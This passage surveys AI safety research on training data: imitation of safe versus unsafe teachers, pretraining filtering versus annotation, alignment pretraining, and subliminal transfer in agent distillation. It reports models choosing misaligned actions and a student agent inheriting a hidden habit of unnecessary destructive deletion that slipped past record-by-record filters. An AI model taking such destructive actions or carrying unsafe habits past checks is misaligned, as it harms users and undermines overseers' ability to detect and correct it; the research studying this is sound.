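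The experiments covered three settings. The first was a mathematical control problem in which the safe teacher guarded against the worst possible disturbances. In the second, a simulated quadcopter flew to different targets, and its safe teacher either avoided forbidden zones (risk avoidance) or allowed for disturbances (risk handling). In the third, a small Llama model handled customer records through a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without instructions to meet safety requirements such as warning the user about an invalid email address.

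| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem, unlimited data | Safe | 0 by definition | 1,265.53 ± 310.44 |
| | Unsafe | 0 by definition | 14.16 ± 2.43 |
| Control problem, limited data | Safe | 2.16 ± 0.83 | 4,018.10 ± 604.55 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 ± 0.99 | 33.76 ± 9.61 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, risk avoidance | 0.61 ± 0.27 | 144.69 ± 15.57 |
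| | Safe, risk handling | 0.71 ± 0.25 | 194.16 ± 35.73 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 24.81 ± 5.20 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 ± 3.46 | 25.94 ± 4.10 |
| | Unsafe | 15.77 ± 2.61 | 16.93 ± 2.14 |

On training tasks, the two kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate. On new tasks, the error with the safe teacher was 89 to 119 times as large as with the other teacher in the control problem, six to eight times as large for the quadcopter, and 1.5 times as large for the language model. The language model comparison is the most relevant to current agents and shows by far the smallest gap.

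A theorem about the control problem suggests a reason. The Lipschitz constant of a rule measures how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly. Here the input is the task and the output is the best way to act. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ and $L_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the constants with and without the safety requirement. Under technical conditions,

$$L_{\text{safe}}\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;L_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

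The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the system responds to its current state and to the controller's actions, $R$ sets the penalty for large actions, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely $A$, $B$ and $R$ are aligned. The factor in front can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, and then the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. When $\kappa$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ all equal 1, the factor exceeds 1 only if $\|A\|$ is below one sixth. In simulations, the safe rule had the larger constant even when the theorem did not guarantee it.

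The errors measure distance from the teacher, not harm, so a large error is not necessarily an unsafe action. A learner trained on a mixed pool might copy the unsafe experts more accurately than the safe ones on new tasks, and so become less safe than the pool's average suggests. This is an inference from the results of Slutzky and colleagues, who trained on each teacher separately.

### Classifiers that supply the missing labels

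Nobody can read an entire pretraining set, so developers use classifiers to estimate which documents are harmful. They can then delete those documents, rewrite them, or add a tag or comment. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information automatically and plan to add filters for individual harms, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scored a pool of 500 billion tokens from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents scoring 3 or more made up 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the pool. If that figure were exact and a filter caught 90% of the harmful text, about 2.8 billion harmful tokens would remain. If this reduced the harmful component's weight tenfold, the context in Wolf and colleagues' theorem would have to be only $2.3/\beta$ sentences longer, or about half a sentence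 if $\beta$ is 5.

Filtering also removes knowledge that has good uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that classifiers struggle with dual-use information, which can help or harm depending on who uses it. The paper still describes filtering as the safer option, because later safeguards are weak.

Minder and colleagues compared filtering out harmful documents with annotating them. For annotation, they inserted into each harmful document a short first-person comment assessing the text against a written set of principles. They did the same for an equal amount of harmless text, so that the commenting voice would not appear only beside harmful material. Later training taught the assistant to speak in that voice. All models in the main comparison had 3 billion parameters.

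The annotated models were better at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers than either the filtered or the unfiltered model. Models with comments from the start of pretraining also followed the principles best and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas. Adding the comments only near the end improved resistance to attacks but not choices in the dilemmas. The benefits shrank when later training did not match the voice in the comments. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes a similar method that regularly inserts short judgements about the safety of the preceding text, and argues that filtering and rewriting alone are not enough.

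Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also found in *Alignment Pretraining* that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems, then tested them with questions that each described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Synthetic documents in the training text covered the situations in one set of questions but not the other.

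| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had little preference. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data based on its subject, including text that was not harmful. After all the models had the same later training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model had a misaligned rate of 34%, compared with 9% for the model with added aligned examples. The model with added misaligned examples also did better than the unfiltered one, so a larger share of bad examples in pretraining did not always make the final model behave worse.

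Classifiers have more trouble with text that looks harmless. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on conversations that had passed content moderation, and the model's misalignment score still rose by 0.13. An ordinary classifier reduced the rise only to 0.12, while one given predictions of how the data would affect the model reduced it to 0.09. Deleting a random half of the data increased the rise to 0.21.

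Training on agent records can pass on an unsafe habit even when no individual record shows it. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model to delete things unnecessarily, then had it produce 400 records of tasks that required no deletion. They discarded every record that contained any of 25 deletion-related word patterns or named a destructive tool, and trained a student model on the rest. On new tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

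The effect ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs, and some of it came from distillation in general rather than from the teacher's habit. In a second test, where the agents could investigate before acting, only the habit's effect remained. In that test, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Using a language model to check each record individually did not prevent the transfer either.

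The filter itself may have created a pattern in the records it kept. In the three runs, it kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the unsafe teacher's 400 records, compared with at least 397 for the harmless teachers used as controls. Dang and colleagues point out that checking records one by one can miss such a pattern across the whole set. A developer who knew which teacher produced each record could avoid the problem by discarding everything from the unsafe teacher, including the records that look safe.
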